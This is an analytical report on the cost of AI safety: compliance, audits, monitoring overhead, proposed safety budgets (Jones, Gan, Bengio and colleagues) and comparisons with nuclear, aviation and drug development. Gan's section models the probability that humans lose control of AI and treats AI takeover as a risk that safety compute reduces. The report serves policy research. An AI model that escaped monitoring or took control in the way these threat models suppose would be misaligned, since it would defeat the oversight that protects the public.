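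AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* is more sceptical and calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable". AEI is a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation. Its analyst asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to play compliance officers and estimate the hours needed to follow some Californian privacy rules and a proposed federal reporting rule for AI. The LessWrong version, *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S*, reports that the models consistently predicted much higher costs than the official estimates. Their answers are weak evidence about what a real compliance officer would need, and none of these rules is SB 53. The warning about official figures is still fair, because an agency that wants to pass a rule has reason to underestimate its cost.

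Illinois' SB 315 does require outside audits, but nobody seems to have published an estimate of their cost. The prices in *Frontier AI Auditing* are the closest substitute. At those prices, each company would pay perhaps half a million dollars if the least demanding kind of audit satisfies the law, and at least $1 million if the law requires the next level up.

| Safeguard | Cost | Measured against | When the developer pays |
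|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring, August 2026 | About 20% | Monitored inference | Every use |
| Anthropic's misuse classifiers, 2025 | 23.7% | Inference by the guarded model | Every use |
| Anthropic's misuse classifiers, 2026 | About 1% | Inference by Claude Opus 4.0 | Every use |
| Agent test suite | About $40,000 | Nine models | Every run |
| Outside audit | About $300,000 to several million dollars | One company | Each audit, or yearly at the upper levels |
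| Staff for EU duties, 2023 draft | 15 months of work | One model | Every model |
| Investigating the Hugging Face attack | $4 million to $15 million in compute | One incident | After the incident |

For a large developer, safeguards that run continuously cost far more than those that laws most often require. Under the assumptions used here, monitoring would cost our firm about two hundred times as much as a $1 million audit.

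### Large and small developers

Audits, legal work and written frameworks cost roughly the same whether a company has fifty employees or five thousand. Suppose these and a basic programme of evaluations cost $5 million a year. That would be 0.08% of our firm's $6 billion research and development budget, but 10% of a start-up's $50 million budget.

Costs that rise with use affect the two firms more equally. If each spends a tenth of its budget on inference that it monitors at a 20% overhead, monitoring takes 2% of either budget. For a fixed cost *F*, a budget *B* and a proportional cost *v*,

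safety share = *F*/*B* + *v*.

The large firm's total is then 2.08% and the start-up's is 12%. Most of the large firm's bill is for monitoring, which it could cut only by monitoring less or more cheaply. The start-up's main problem is the fixed $5 million, so a shared testing service or a simpler audit would help it a great deal. Published research also helps, because a small company can read how Anthropic's classifiers work without needing the large team that developed them.

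A real start-up might not face the whole $5 million. California reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, though ZwillGen notes that every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The EU's threshold depends on training compute, not revenue, so a new company that raises enough money for one very large training run could have to meet the EU's duties before it has sold anything. As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies will be able to cross a fixed compute threshold, and the same compliance bill will take a larger share of their budgets. The European Commission can update the threshold for this and other reasons.

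Safety can therefore take a small share of spending at OpenAI or Google DeepMind and still be expensive for others who can build a dangerous model. The leading developers may also be able to afford precautions that take 10% of a start-up's spending.

### Safeguards without a price

The costs so far are all for safeguards that already exist. Nobody has a dependable way to make a highly capable system pursue what its developer intends, so the cost of that safeguard isn't included. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, and that it therefore relied heavily on security and on isolating its models. Developers now spend more on monitoring and containment than they would need to if alignment were dependable.

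The list also omits proof that a system is safe. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) says that developers cannot test a model's alignment exhaustively and have to use indirect measures. Other dangerous industries write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases as a goal and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. A company can estimate the salaries of the people who would write a safety case, but not the cost of evidence that it doesn't know how to collect.

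Research may lower the running costs of safeguards, since one round of it cut the overhead of misuse classifiers from almost a quarter to about 1%. But Anthropic already had a working classifier when it set out to reduce its overhead. For alignment, the research might take three years or thirty, and the resulting method might add nothing to the cost of a model or double it. Adding up the costs of known safeguards therefore sets a minimum, but no maximum, on what a developer would have to spend to make a much more capable system safe.

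## How much should be spent, according to those who have estimated it?

Several researchers have estimated how much should be spent on safety without first listing the safeguards the money would pay for. Their proposals include a third of AI research budgets, a quarter of a developer's compute and several percent of a country's economic output, all far above what developers report spending now. Nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety work reduces the danger, so the researchers either assume a figure or leave it out of their estimates.

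### One third of research budgets

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on safety and ethical use. *Science* published the final version in May 2024. Its 25 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the methods behind today's AI systems, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

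The proposal describes a third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", though a company that spent the other two thirds on capabilities would spend twice as much on them as on safety. The proposal also covers more than safety work as defined here. Its list of research problems includes reducing bias, making systems reliable in unfamiliar situations and building defences against other people's misuse of AI. A developer could therefore count a good deal of ordinary product engineering towards its third.

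Their main reason is the size of the stakes, which extend to human extinction. They add that researchers have done comparatively little work on these problems, that training bigger models won't solve them, and that some may need breakthroughs. As evidence of neglect, they cite an estimate that only 1 to 3% of AI publications concern safety, but the share of publications is a poor guide to spending for the reasons given earlier.

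All this supports spending much more, but it gives no reason to choose a third over a fifth or a half. Bengio and colleagues don't estimate how much the money would reduce the risk, and they acknowledge that technical work may not solve the problems in time. The figure is best read as a judgement about priorities by well-informed people, some of whom work in fields that would receive the extra public money.

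To satisfy the proposal without changing its $6 billion research and development budget, our hypothetical firm would have to raise safety spending from $200 million to $2 billion. That would take money away from capabilities, because other research would shrink from $5.8 billion to $4 billion. The firm could instead keep other research at $5.8 billion by raising safety spending to $2.9 billion and the total budget to $8.7 billion.

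### Jones's model

Jones asks how much a whole country should spend. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year) as people limited their activity to avoid the disease. Covid had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least that large. Jones concedes there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount to give up for Covid, so he uses it only as a benchmark and builds a model to estimate a better one.

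The model has one typical person, who divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. At the end of a period, ten years in the main case, a catastrophe either kills everyone or doesn't. Spending more on safety means consuming less now but having a better chance of living out the rest of one's life. The best amount is the point at which another dollar of safety is worth exactly as much as another dollar of consumption. If *s* is the share of income spent on safety, this condition becomes

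*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests that it is at least 0.01. He takes a risk of 1%. For the value of life, he uses the $10 million that American agencies typically apply when they write safety rules, which is about 180 times the $56,000 that the average American consumes in a year. Multiplying the three gives

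0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018,

or 1.8% of GDP.

The full model replaces the single effectiveness figure with two assumptions. Half of the 1% risk is beyond the reach of any amount of money. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest, and each further year's GDP would remove half of what then remained. With these inputs, Jones calculates that the best course is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He then changes one input at a time:

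| Input | Main case | Alternatives | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without any safety spending | 1% | 0.5%, 2% | 8.3%, 23.2% |
| Part of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 20%, 80% | 5.9%, 20.8% |
| Part of that which one year's GDP removes | 50% | 20%, 80% | 7.2%, 12.5% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million, $15 million | 8.3%, 20.2% |
| Years until the catastrophe | 10 | 5, 20 | 16.9%, 10.2% |

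Because these inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random, with the risk anywhere from 0 to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. In the remaining third it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. When he allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. In an interview for Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026), Jones said he couldn't give an exact figure but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

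### A problem with the units

The larger results are hard to reconcile with Jones's own inputs. Jones values a life at $10 million, so removing the entire 1% risk would be worth $100,000 to each person. American GDP is about $86,000 per person, so this equals roughly 12% of GDP a year for ten years. Yet in the main case people pay 15.8% a year to remove only a third of the risk. Over ten years, each person spends about $136,000 for a reduction worth $33,000. That is about $41 million per statistical life saved, four times the value Jones uses.

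The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, but he measures income and safety spending in ten-year periods, and the calculation compares the two without converting them. It therefore weighs the benefit of ten years of spending against roughly one year of its cost.

Putting both sides in the same units changes the answer greatly. In the main case, even the first dollar spent on safety would buy only about 42 cents' worth of lower risk, so the best amount to spend is zero. The rough estimate of 1.8% becomes 1.8% of a single year's GDP, or 0.18% a year for ten years.

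Large spending can still be reasonable after the correction, because 1% is a low estimate of the danger. In a survey that Jones cites, the median AI researcher put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With a risk of 5% and his other inputs unchanged, the corrected model gives about 8% of GDP a year for a decade. Spending on that scale is therefore justified only if the risk is higher than Jones assumed or there are more effective ways to reduce it. When Jones published the paper as a book chapter, he still concluded in the abstract that spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified in most of the cases he considered.

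### What the GDP figures mean for the AI industry

One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, citing the company's registration statement. At that rate, Anthropic would spend about $22 billion a year, and 1% of GDP is about fourteen times as much.

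A total for the industry is harder to find. Adding up the leading developers would miss most of it, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google's AI laboratories and Meta's together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Suppose Anthropic's $22 billion buys a tenth of the world total, which would then cost about $220 billion a year. Jones's percentages would compare with it as follows:

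| Share of US GDP | Dollars a year | Divided by Anthropic's compute bill | Divided by $220 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% (rough estimate, corrected) | $56 billion | 2.5 | 25% |
| 1% | $310 billion | 14 | 140% |
| 8.1% (average of the simulations) | $2.5 trillion | 113 | 1,140% |

Only the spending in the first row could plausibly come out of AI companies' existing budgets. For the other two, governments would need to pay for something much bigger than today's AI safety research, presumably including defences against engineered viruses and cyberattacks.

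Some comparisons with current spending exaggerate the gap. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), a 2025 Effective Altruism Forum post by Impatient_Longtermist, put global AI safety spending in 2024 at just over $100 million. The United States alone would have to spend 3,000 to 15,000 times that amount to match Jones's figures.

But Anthropic alone probably now spends several times $100 million a year on safety. At least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, or about $16 billion at an annual rate, went to uses other than serving paying customers. If even half of that was for research, and 6% of the research compute went to safety, then safety compute alone cost nearly $500 million a year. One percent of GDP would still be more than 600 times that amount.

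### The value of a life and of future people

The $10 million figure is a value of a statistical life, which agencies derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. A commenter on Impatient_Longtermist's post objected that charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates them for cost-effectiveness, save lives in poor countries for about $5,000 each, 2,000 times less. The commenter argued that the same money would save far more lives there, and with near certainty. Impatient_Longtermist agreed but replied that Jones was addressing policymakers, who already use the $10 million figure and count only American lives in their analyses.

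The objection is strong for a donor who cares equally about everyone. It is weaker against Jones's argument, because $5,000 is what it costs to save a life and $10 million is the value placed on one. A government can sensibly pay $1 million to save a citizen whose life it values at $10 million, even though a charity abroad could save two hundred people with the same money. It should still look for cheaper ways to save its citizens, such as safer roads, before paying $10 million per life saved through AI safety.

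Jones's main results also assume that people care only about themselves. He adds a modest amount of altruism by counting as many future people as are alive today and valuing each of their lives at twice the remaining life of an average American. This raises optimal spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP in the main case, and from 8.1% to 18.4% on average across the simulations. After the correction for units, the same change raises optimal spending in the main case from zero to between 3% and 5% of GDP a year, depending on how one discounts future lives.

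The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a higher figure in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They find that a planner who weighs society's welfare over an unlimited future would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid extinction, even at the very low risk they associate with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, a well-known sceptic of such dangers. But their estimate assumes that the money makes a good outcome certain, and a programme that removed only part of the risk would be worth less.

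### Minimum shares of compute

The remaining proposals concern how a developer divides its compute. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI development, suggests rules in *How to pace the US frontier* for when AI can fully automate software engineering. The government would require each leading company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.

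The proposed 25% is a share of all compute, whereas Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute only. Since 30% of all compute remains for research, the proposal would give safety five sixths of research compute.

Companies would have to publish the code and results of the safety research, with limited exceptions. A firm that secretly used this compute to improve its models would then have to share the improvements with its rivals, so auditors would not have to decide whether each project was really about safety. The group recommends starting with a minimum of about 5%, which would do little harm even if companies misused all of it, and raising it once the system works. It also suggests trying out a minimum of 5 to 20% now.

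The AI Futures Project worked out its example figures of 70% and 25% in less than a week and calls them tentative. Most of the slowdown would come from cutting capabilities research to 5%. If the proposal reduced the danger, it would be hard to tell how much of the reduction was due to the 25%.

### Gan's compute model

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to calculate what extra safety compute would achieve. He models one laboratory that normally puts 50% of its compute into capabilities research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Over 18 months, its systems progress from automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts at almost everything. If the laboratory moves at full speed, the probability in his model that humans permanently lose control of AI during that time is 75%.

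In Gan's main case, a regulator can move compute to safety as long as customers lose services worth no more than 11.5% of what they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months of service. If all the extra compute comes from customers and the split stays constant, safety's share of compute can rise from 5% to 14.8%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%.

Timing matters too, though less than the amount. The best schedule Gan found starts with more than a third of compute in safety and returns to 5% by the midpoint of capabilities progress. It lowers the probability to 51% with the same loss to customers. Safety knowledge gained early protects against all the later dangers, and customers lose less when compute is taken from them at the start, when models are weaker and there are fewer chips to run them. If the probability at full speed is 25% instead, the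 same approach reduces it to 14%.

These results depend on how quickly safety research makes AI less dangerous. Gan lets safety knowledge grow in proportion to

½ + ½√(*s* / 5%),

where *s* is safety's share of compute. The first half stands for what a laboratory learns without dedicated compute, for instance by studying the models it has already released. The second half has diminishing returns. Raising the share from 5% to 14.8% therefore speeds up learning by only 36%.

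Such a modest increase has a large effect because Gan assumes that a year of safety work at the normal 5% share cuts every later danger by almost two thirds. He derived this rate from the AI Futures Project's judgements that a full-speed transition carries a 75% chance of AI takeover and that strict regulation might reduce it to 40%. Gan treats 40% as the risk after a 12-month pause and works out how productive safety research would have to be to lower the risk that far. The AI Futures Project gave both numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how hard alignment is.

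Gan's best customer-funded schedule leaves the risk at 58% instead of 51% if the pause would reduce it only to 50%, and at 43% if the pause would reduce it to 30%. His main case also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months. In one case where the danger continues, he tests a constant split with a similar safety share and finds that the probability of catastrophe is above 99%.

The 14.8% share follows from the 11.5% limit Gan chose for customers' losses, and he doesn't claim it is the right share. A looser limit would allow a larger share for safety. When customers can lose 69% of their services, the best schedule that doesn't cut capabilities research still has a 30% probability of catastrophe. Cutting capabilities research as well lowers the probability to between 14.5% and 21%, depending on how much of the laboratory's compute customers can use. No share in these results brings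 the risk below 1%.

Gan also asks whether the extra compute for safety should come from serving customers or from capabilities research. Slowing research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it delays both better models and the point when research compute can be switched to serving customers. In his main case, it is better to take compute from customers. If research uses more than 64% of compute, a small cut to it causes little delay, and it becomes better to take compute from research. He concludes from Anthropic's 73% that extra safety compute there should come from capabilities work, though that percentage also includes free users and the company's own use of its models.

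### Why the estimates differ

| Source | Proposed or calculated share | Share of what | What determines the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | At least 33% | AI research and development budgets | The authors' judgement |
| Jones | 8.1% a year on average, before correction | US GDP | Assumed ranges for risk, value of life and effectiveness |
| *The Economics of p(doom)* | At least 10% a year | Consumption | The value of removing the risk entirely |
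| AI Futures Project | 25%, after trials at 5 to 20% | One company's compute | A tentative example |
| Gan | 14.8% if constant | One laboratory's compute | A chosen limit on customers' losses |

The estimates vary partly because they are shares of different totals, shown in the third column. One percent of GDP is more than fifty times our firm's whole research and development budget. The estimates also assume different levels of danger, from 1% in Jones's main case to 75% in Gan's.

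The estimates differ most in how much risk an extra dollar removes. In Gan's version with a 25% risk, the constant split lowers the risk to 16%, a reduction of about a third. A laboratory that started with Anthropic's compute bill of $22 billion a year and doubled its spending every six months would spend about $110 billion over the 18 months, including $11 billion on the extra safety compute. In Jones's main case, removing a third of the risk costs 1.58 years of American GDP, or about $49 trillion. Safety spending is therefore more than four thousand times as effective per dollar in Gan's model as in Jones's. The difference would still be very large if several laboratories had to make the same change, or if staff costs doubled the bill.

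Neither assumption has much evidence behind it. Jones picked a middle value and then tried almost the whole range of possible values, while Gan relied on a forecasting group's example. Developers can count how many attacks a misuse classifier blocks, but they can't yet calculate from that count how much the probability of a catastrophe changes.

The best safety budget is largest when safety work is useful but expensive. The best amount to spend is zero if a dollar achieves almost nothing, as in a third of Jones's simulations. If a dollar achieves a great deal, a fairly small sum removes most of the risk that money can remove, and further spending is wasted. More effective work can therefore call for a smaller budget. In Jones's table, raising the effect of spending one year's GDP from 50% to 80% lowers the best spending from 15.8% to 12.5%.

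Effectiveness also depends on how fast the money arrives. At our firm's cost of $750,000 for each member of its safety staff, $310 billion a year would employ more than 400,000 people. That is about 1,100 times as many as Glass.ai counted at four leading laboratories. The first few thousand might work on problems that today's teams have had to leave aside. The rest would take years to train, but Jones's model treats their work as equally productive from the first year.

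## How large is the safety share in nuclear power and aviation?

Neither nuclear power nor aviation has an agreed safety share to compare with AI's. The available figures run from well under 1% to more than 80% because they measure different things, such as a regulator's fee, the rising cost of one building and the labour behind a line of flight software. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) groups both industries with AI and some biological research as "security-critical" sectors, since the worst events in each could kill thousands of people within months. If AI is that dangerous, one might expect its developers to spend a similar share on safety, which makes the two industries natural benchmarks.

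### Building a reactor

American nuclear plants became much more expensive as the industry built more of them. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined 107 plants and found that construction costs, excluding interest, more than doubled each time total US nuclear capacity doubled. For three of the four standard designs studied, the first plant was the cheapest.

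They then split the increase between 1976 and 1987 into 61 categories for one standard plant. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, accounted for 72% of the increase. The government database behind these figures attributes this to a surge of new safety rules, but also to rework, constantly changing designs, inflexible quality checks and low morale. Nobody has divided the 72% among these causes, so it can't be treated as the share due to safety.

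Eash-Gates and colleagues come closer to one for the containment building, the airtight shell of steel and concrete that contains radioactive material during an accident. The building's direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30% of the rise to safety staff on site, including government inspectors, whose checks slowed construction. Another 30% or so came from research and development, including new designs. Most of the rest came from what they call "worsening despite doing", a decline in workers' performance for reasons such as poor morale and missing tools.

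Thirty percent of an increase is less than 30% of the cost. If a cost grows by a factor *k*, and safety checks cause a fraction *f* of the growth, their share of the final cost is

*f*(1 − 1/*k*).

With *f* at 30%, the share is 15% if the cost doubled and 20% if it tripled. The direct cost of the containment building was only 3 to 4% of the whole plant's cost in 1976 and 1987, so 15% of it is about 0.5% of the plant's cost. Eash-Gates and colleagues think their findings may apply to other structures built on site, and civil works as a whole make up 30 to 50% of a plant's cost. If safety checks made up 15% of the cost of all civil works, they would make up 4.5 to 7.5% of the plant's cost.

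These percentages cover only the checks added since 1976. The containment building's safety share is about 15% if one counts only the inspectors' effect on construction. But the building exists mainly for safety, so a definition based on purpose would count nearly all of its cost.

The figure of 30% also leaves out safety improvements in the design. A newer Westinghouse reactor uses natural air flow for emergency cooling, so it depends less on operators. This required a gap between the steel vessel and the surrounding concrete, and each layer had to be strong enough to stand by itself. The steel was five times as thick in 2017 as in 1987, which contributed more to the later rise in cost than any other change. Eash-Gates and colleagues assign this change to research and development because the new design was also supposed to be simpler and easier to build.

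### How much of that money buys safety?

Critics of nuclear regulation argue that much of the extra spending added little physical protection. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, cites a 1980 estimate from Oak Ridge National Laboratory that the volume of materials in a plant grew by 25 to 50% between the early 1970s and 1980, far too little to explain the rise in total cost. It also cites an OECD Nuclear Energy Agency study, which found that indirect costs were the main cause of overruns in estimates made from 2010 to 2020, and that labour made up 80% of them.

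More spending on engineers and managers could result from excessive regulation, bad management or both. Interviews from the period provide good evidence of bad management. They suggest skilled workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because materials or tools were missing, work areas were overcrowded or different crews' schedules clashed. But regulation probably mattered too. The rate at which nuclear workers installed steel and concrete fell five to six times as fast as in construction generally, with a sharp drop just after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. MIT News, summarising research by Eash-Gates and colleagues, describes safety regulation as one of numerous causes.

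Even when a safety rule clearly caused a cost, the spending may not have made anyone safer. If an inspector stops work for a day and finds a cracked weld, the delay improves safety. But if a crew tears out sound pipework because the rules changed halfway through construction, part of the cost comes from bad timing, and the builder would have avoided it if the same rule had come two years earlier. A safety share that includes both costs overstates how much protection the money bought.

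### Running a reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges the owner of an operating power reactor roughly $5 million a year, plus hourly fees for some reviews and inspections. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 92% of the time produces about 8 million megawatt-hours a year, worth about $320 million at $40 per megawatt-hour. The annual fee would be 1.6% of that revenue.

The fee funds the regulator but not the plant's own guards, inspections, emergency drills, records and equipment upgrades. If these required 100 extra employees at $200,000 each, they would cost $20 million a year, and the total would rise to 7.8% of revenue. The true number is hard to establish because an owner with billions of dollars invested in a plant would want guards and inspections even without a regulator.

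### Approving an aircraft

Before selling a new type of aircraft, a manufacturer has to show regulators that the design meets their safety rules. The share of development cost that goes to this process, called certification, is hard to determine. Siemens claims in *Verification management* that certification can take "as much as 75%" of a programme's total cost. That is a maximum, and Siemens sells software that it says reduces the cost, so 75% is not a reliable figure for a typical airliner.

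Siemens elsewhere estimates a cost of $1 million for the smallest category of aircraft, those with three seats or fewer. It also describes a flight-test programme for Boeing's 787-10 that took 900 hours in three aircraft, along with more than 4,000 documents. Boeing would have flown a new airliner for many hours before selling it even if the law didn't require it, so only part of the programme's cost is due to certification.

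Regulators' fees are much easier to find but much less informative. The European Commission's draft *Commission Regulation … on the fees and charges* (2013) set a flat fee of €1,785,000 for certifying the largest aeroplanes. The Commission has since replaced its fee schedule, most recently with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2347* (2025). If an airliner cost €10 billion to develop and its maker paid the 2013 fee every year for ten years, the fees would total less than 0.2% of the development cost.

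The fees are so small because manufacturers do most of the work. According to GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, American and European regulators oversee certification by reviewing manufacturers' internal audits and conducting their own. Manufacturers employ the engineers who run the tests and write the documents, and this work is hard to separate from ordinary engineering.

Airlines have the same difficulty with maintenance. By a common rule of thumb, it makes up about a tenth of an airline's operating costs, but an airline would service its engines even if failures never hurt anyone, because a grounded aircraft earns nothing. Training costs are even harder to isolate, because airlines often count pilots' simulator hours as a crew cost.

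### Flight software

The best figures are for aviation software, because the industry sets stricter requirements for programs that carry greater risks. Its main standard, DO-178C, assigns software to level A if a failure could be catastrophic and to level E if a failure would not affect safety. Levels B, C and D cover hazardous, major and minor failures. Levels closer to A require more documents, reviews and tests.

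Koopman's *Cost of highly safety critical software* (2018) reproduces figures from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL for how many lines of code a developer completes in a day. They refer to DO-178B, the previous version of the standard. Dividing the level D rate by each of the others, slow teams by slow and fast by fast, gives the relative labour in each line:

| Level | Effect of a failure | Lines a day | Labour per line, level D = 1 | Share of labour beyond level D |
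|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 3–12 | 5.3–8.3 | 81–88% |
| B | Hazardous | 8–20 | 3.1–3.2 | 68–69% |
| C | Major | 15–40 | 1.6–1.7 | 38–40% |
| D | Minor | 25–64 | 1 | 0% |

By this measure, more than four fifths of the labour in the most critical software goes beyond what level D requires. Some of that difference probably reflects harder programming problems rather than stricter rules. The share also depends on the baseline. In Koopman's experience, good teams writing very reliable software that isn't life-critical complete up to 16 lines a day. A fast level A team completes 12, so it needs only a third more labour per line.

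Hilderman's *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits* gives much lower figures. He estimates that level D software costs 15% more than medium-quality commercial software and that level C takes 35% more effort than level D. Level C therefore costs about 1.55 times as much as the commercial software (1.15 × 1.35), and the extra work is 36% of the total. He thinks level A software costs barely more than level B, because most of the additional reliability comes from duplicate hardware. Hilderman's consultancy helps companies meet the standard, so he has an interest in making it look affordable.

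Dmitriev, Zafar and colleagues (2020) write in *A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process* that the growth in cost at level C can exceed 150%. Taken literally, this means level C software can cost more than two and a half times as much as ordinary software, with the extra work making up more than 60% of the total. But they use the same baseline as Hilderman, whose figures give a total of 155% of the ordinary cost. If Dmitriev and colleagues meant the total rather than the growth, the two estimates agree.

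*ESBMC* (2026) estimates that certifying a complex system at level A costs more than $25 million, or about $100 per line of code. It also gives a rate of 3 to 12 lines a day, the same as EUROCONTROL's, so it may not be an independent source. If an engineer costs $1,000 a day, that rate works out to between $83 and $333 per line. *DesCert* (2022) calls certification the most expensive part of developing safety-critical software, which is consistent with both the high and the low estimates.

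### What companies would do anyway

A survey for the Federal Aviation Administration asked how much of this work companies would do if DO-178B didn't require it. *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification* (Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues, 1999) reports that about 73% of respondents said their companies would do as much or almost as much quality assurance. For traceability, which means linking every requirement to the code and tests that fulfil it, the figure was 66%, though 55% considered its cost substantial.

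Support was much weaker for one demanding type of testing that the standard requires only at level A. It must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if software deploys a brake only when the wheels are down and the aircraft is slow enough, the tests must show that changing either condition alone can change whether the brake deploys. About three quarters of respondents called the cost of this testing substantial or nearly prohibitive, and only 24% thought their companies would do as much or almost as much of it without the rule.

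Yet 21 of the 116 people who had found errors this way said some of the errors were safety-critical. Many companies might therefore cut back on a precaution that occasionally catches a dangerous fault. The survey is old, its sample was not random and the respondents were guessing about their employers. It also counts people rather than dollars, so it can't be used to divide up the costs in the table. But it shows how differently companies can value two precautions in the same certification bill.

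Assurance can also become cheaper without an obvious loss of safety. *Software Assurance Approaches, Considerations, and Limitations* (Heimdahl, Leveson et al., 2016) describes avionics software as relatively free from errors but "quite expensive". It reports that Dassault and Airbus saved money by replacing some tests with mathematical proofs that the code meets its specification. It also cites a 2013 finding that every reported software incident in commercial aviation had come from components with incorrect requirements. Better testing against those requirements would not have prevented the incidents, so a company might gain more safety by moving some of its testing budget to the earlier work of setting requirements.

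### Drug development

Drug companies spend a much larger part of their development budgets on testing. Trials in people usually account for more than half of the cash cost of a new medicine in estimates that include failed drugs. Early trials mostly check for harmful effects and a tolerable dose. Later, larger trials test whether the drug works and also record side effects. American law has required proof of effectiveness since 1962, when Congress tightened the rules after the thalidomide disaster.

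Only part of this is safety spending, and the same patients provide evidence on both whether the drug is safe and whether it works. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, a company must give the drug to about 3,000 people. If it would need only 2,000 to show that the drug works, leaving out safety would shrink the trial by 1,000 patients, or a third. But a trial run only to test safety would still need all 3,000. Safety's share of the trial is therefore a third if safety is counted as the addition, or the whole trial if efficacy is. If trials take 60% of the development budget, safety takes between 20% and 60%.

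A company also needs evidence that its drug works in order to persuade doctors to prescribe it and insurers to pay for it. The closest equivalent at an AI developer would be all testing of a model, including tests of coding ability and usefulness to customers as well as tests for dangerous behaviour.

### AI beside the other industries

| Industry and figure | Share | Divided by | What it counts |
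|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, containment building | About 15% if the cost doubled | Direct cost of the building in 2017 | Slower work because of on-site safety checks added since 1976 |
| Nuclear, annual fee | 1.6% | Revenue of a hypothetical reactor | The regulator's main charge |
| Aviation, certification fee in the 2013 draft | Under 0.2% | Hypothetical development cost of €10 billion | The regulator's charge for ten years |
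| Aviation, level C software (Hilderman) | 36% | Cost of developing the software | All work beyond ordinary commercial software |
| Aviation, level A software (EUROCONTROL) | 81–88% | Labour per line of code | All labour beyond level D |
| Aviation, maintenance | About 10% | An airline's operating costs | All upkeep |
| Medicine, human trials | More than 50% | Cash cost of development | Tests of both safety and effectiveness |
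| AI, Anthropic's estimate | About 6% | Research and development compute | Work mainly about safety |
| AI, Glass.ai's count | About 3.4% | Staff at four laboratories | People identified as safety staff |
| AI, OpenAI's monitoring | About 20% | The inference it monitors | One safeguard |

The fairest comparison is between flight software and the AI laboratories' staff, because both figures mostly describe skilled product development work. However, Hilderman's 36% includes ordinary reviews and documentation, while Glass.ai tried to count safety specialists. A comparable AI figure would also include the extra time that all the other engineers spend checking their work, compared with engineers at an ordinary software firm.

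Drug trials and AI safety research can both be measured as a share of a development budget, provided that the AI figure also includes tests of whether the model is useful. Airline maintenance and AI monitoring are both continuing costs that rise with use, but OpenAI's 20% would have to be recalculated as a share of all operating costs before it could be compared with the airlines' 10%. The two regulators' fees and the containment building are poor comparisons for any of the AI figures, because each covers only a small part of its industry's safety work.

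Some critics would reject any comparison of AI with nuclear power or aviation. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and lists common objections to doing so, such as that AI has uses throughout the economy and that its development is fast and hard to predict. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two cases differ, since it may show why a policy would not transfer. Safety shares are a good example, because the reasons that nuclear and aviation percentages transfer badly to AI also explain what an AI percentage leaves out.

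### Why the percentages transfer badly

Engineers in older industries build safety into the product. The price of an aircraft includes a second hydraulic system, and the price of a nuclear plant includes thicker steel around the reactor. AI developers have some safeguards like this. Anthropic's misuse probe costs almost nothing to run, and safety training changes the same weights that make the model useful. As developers build more safety into a model's design, the safety team's share of the budget could fall while the product gets safer.

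Regulation also set the safety share in many of the older industries, often after accidents. The American nuclear regulator placed resident inspectors at construction sites and required more documentation around the time of Three Mile Island. A high share in such an industry reflects legal requirements and is weak evidence of what companies would choose to spend. AI developers have faced few comparable rules so far, so their figures are closer to a voluntary level. A fairer comparison would use what aviation companies spent before DO-178, but those figures would be hard to compare with a modern AI laboratory's for other reasons.

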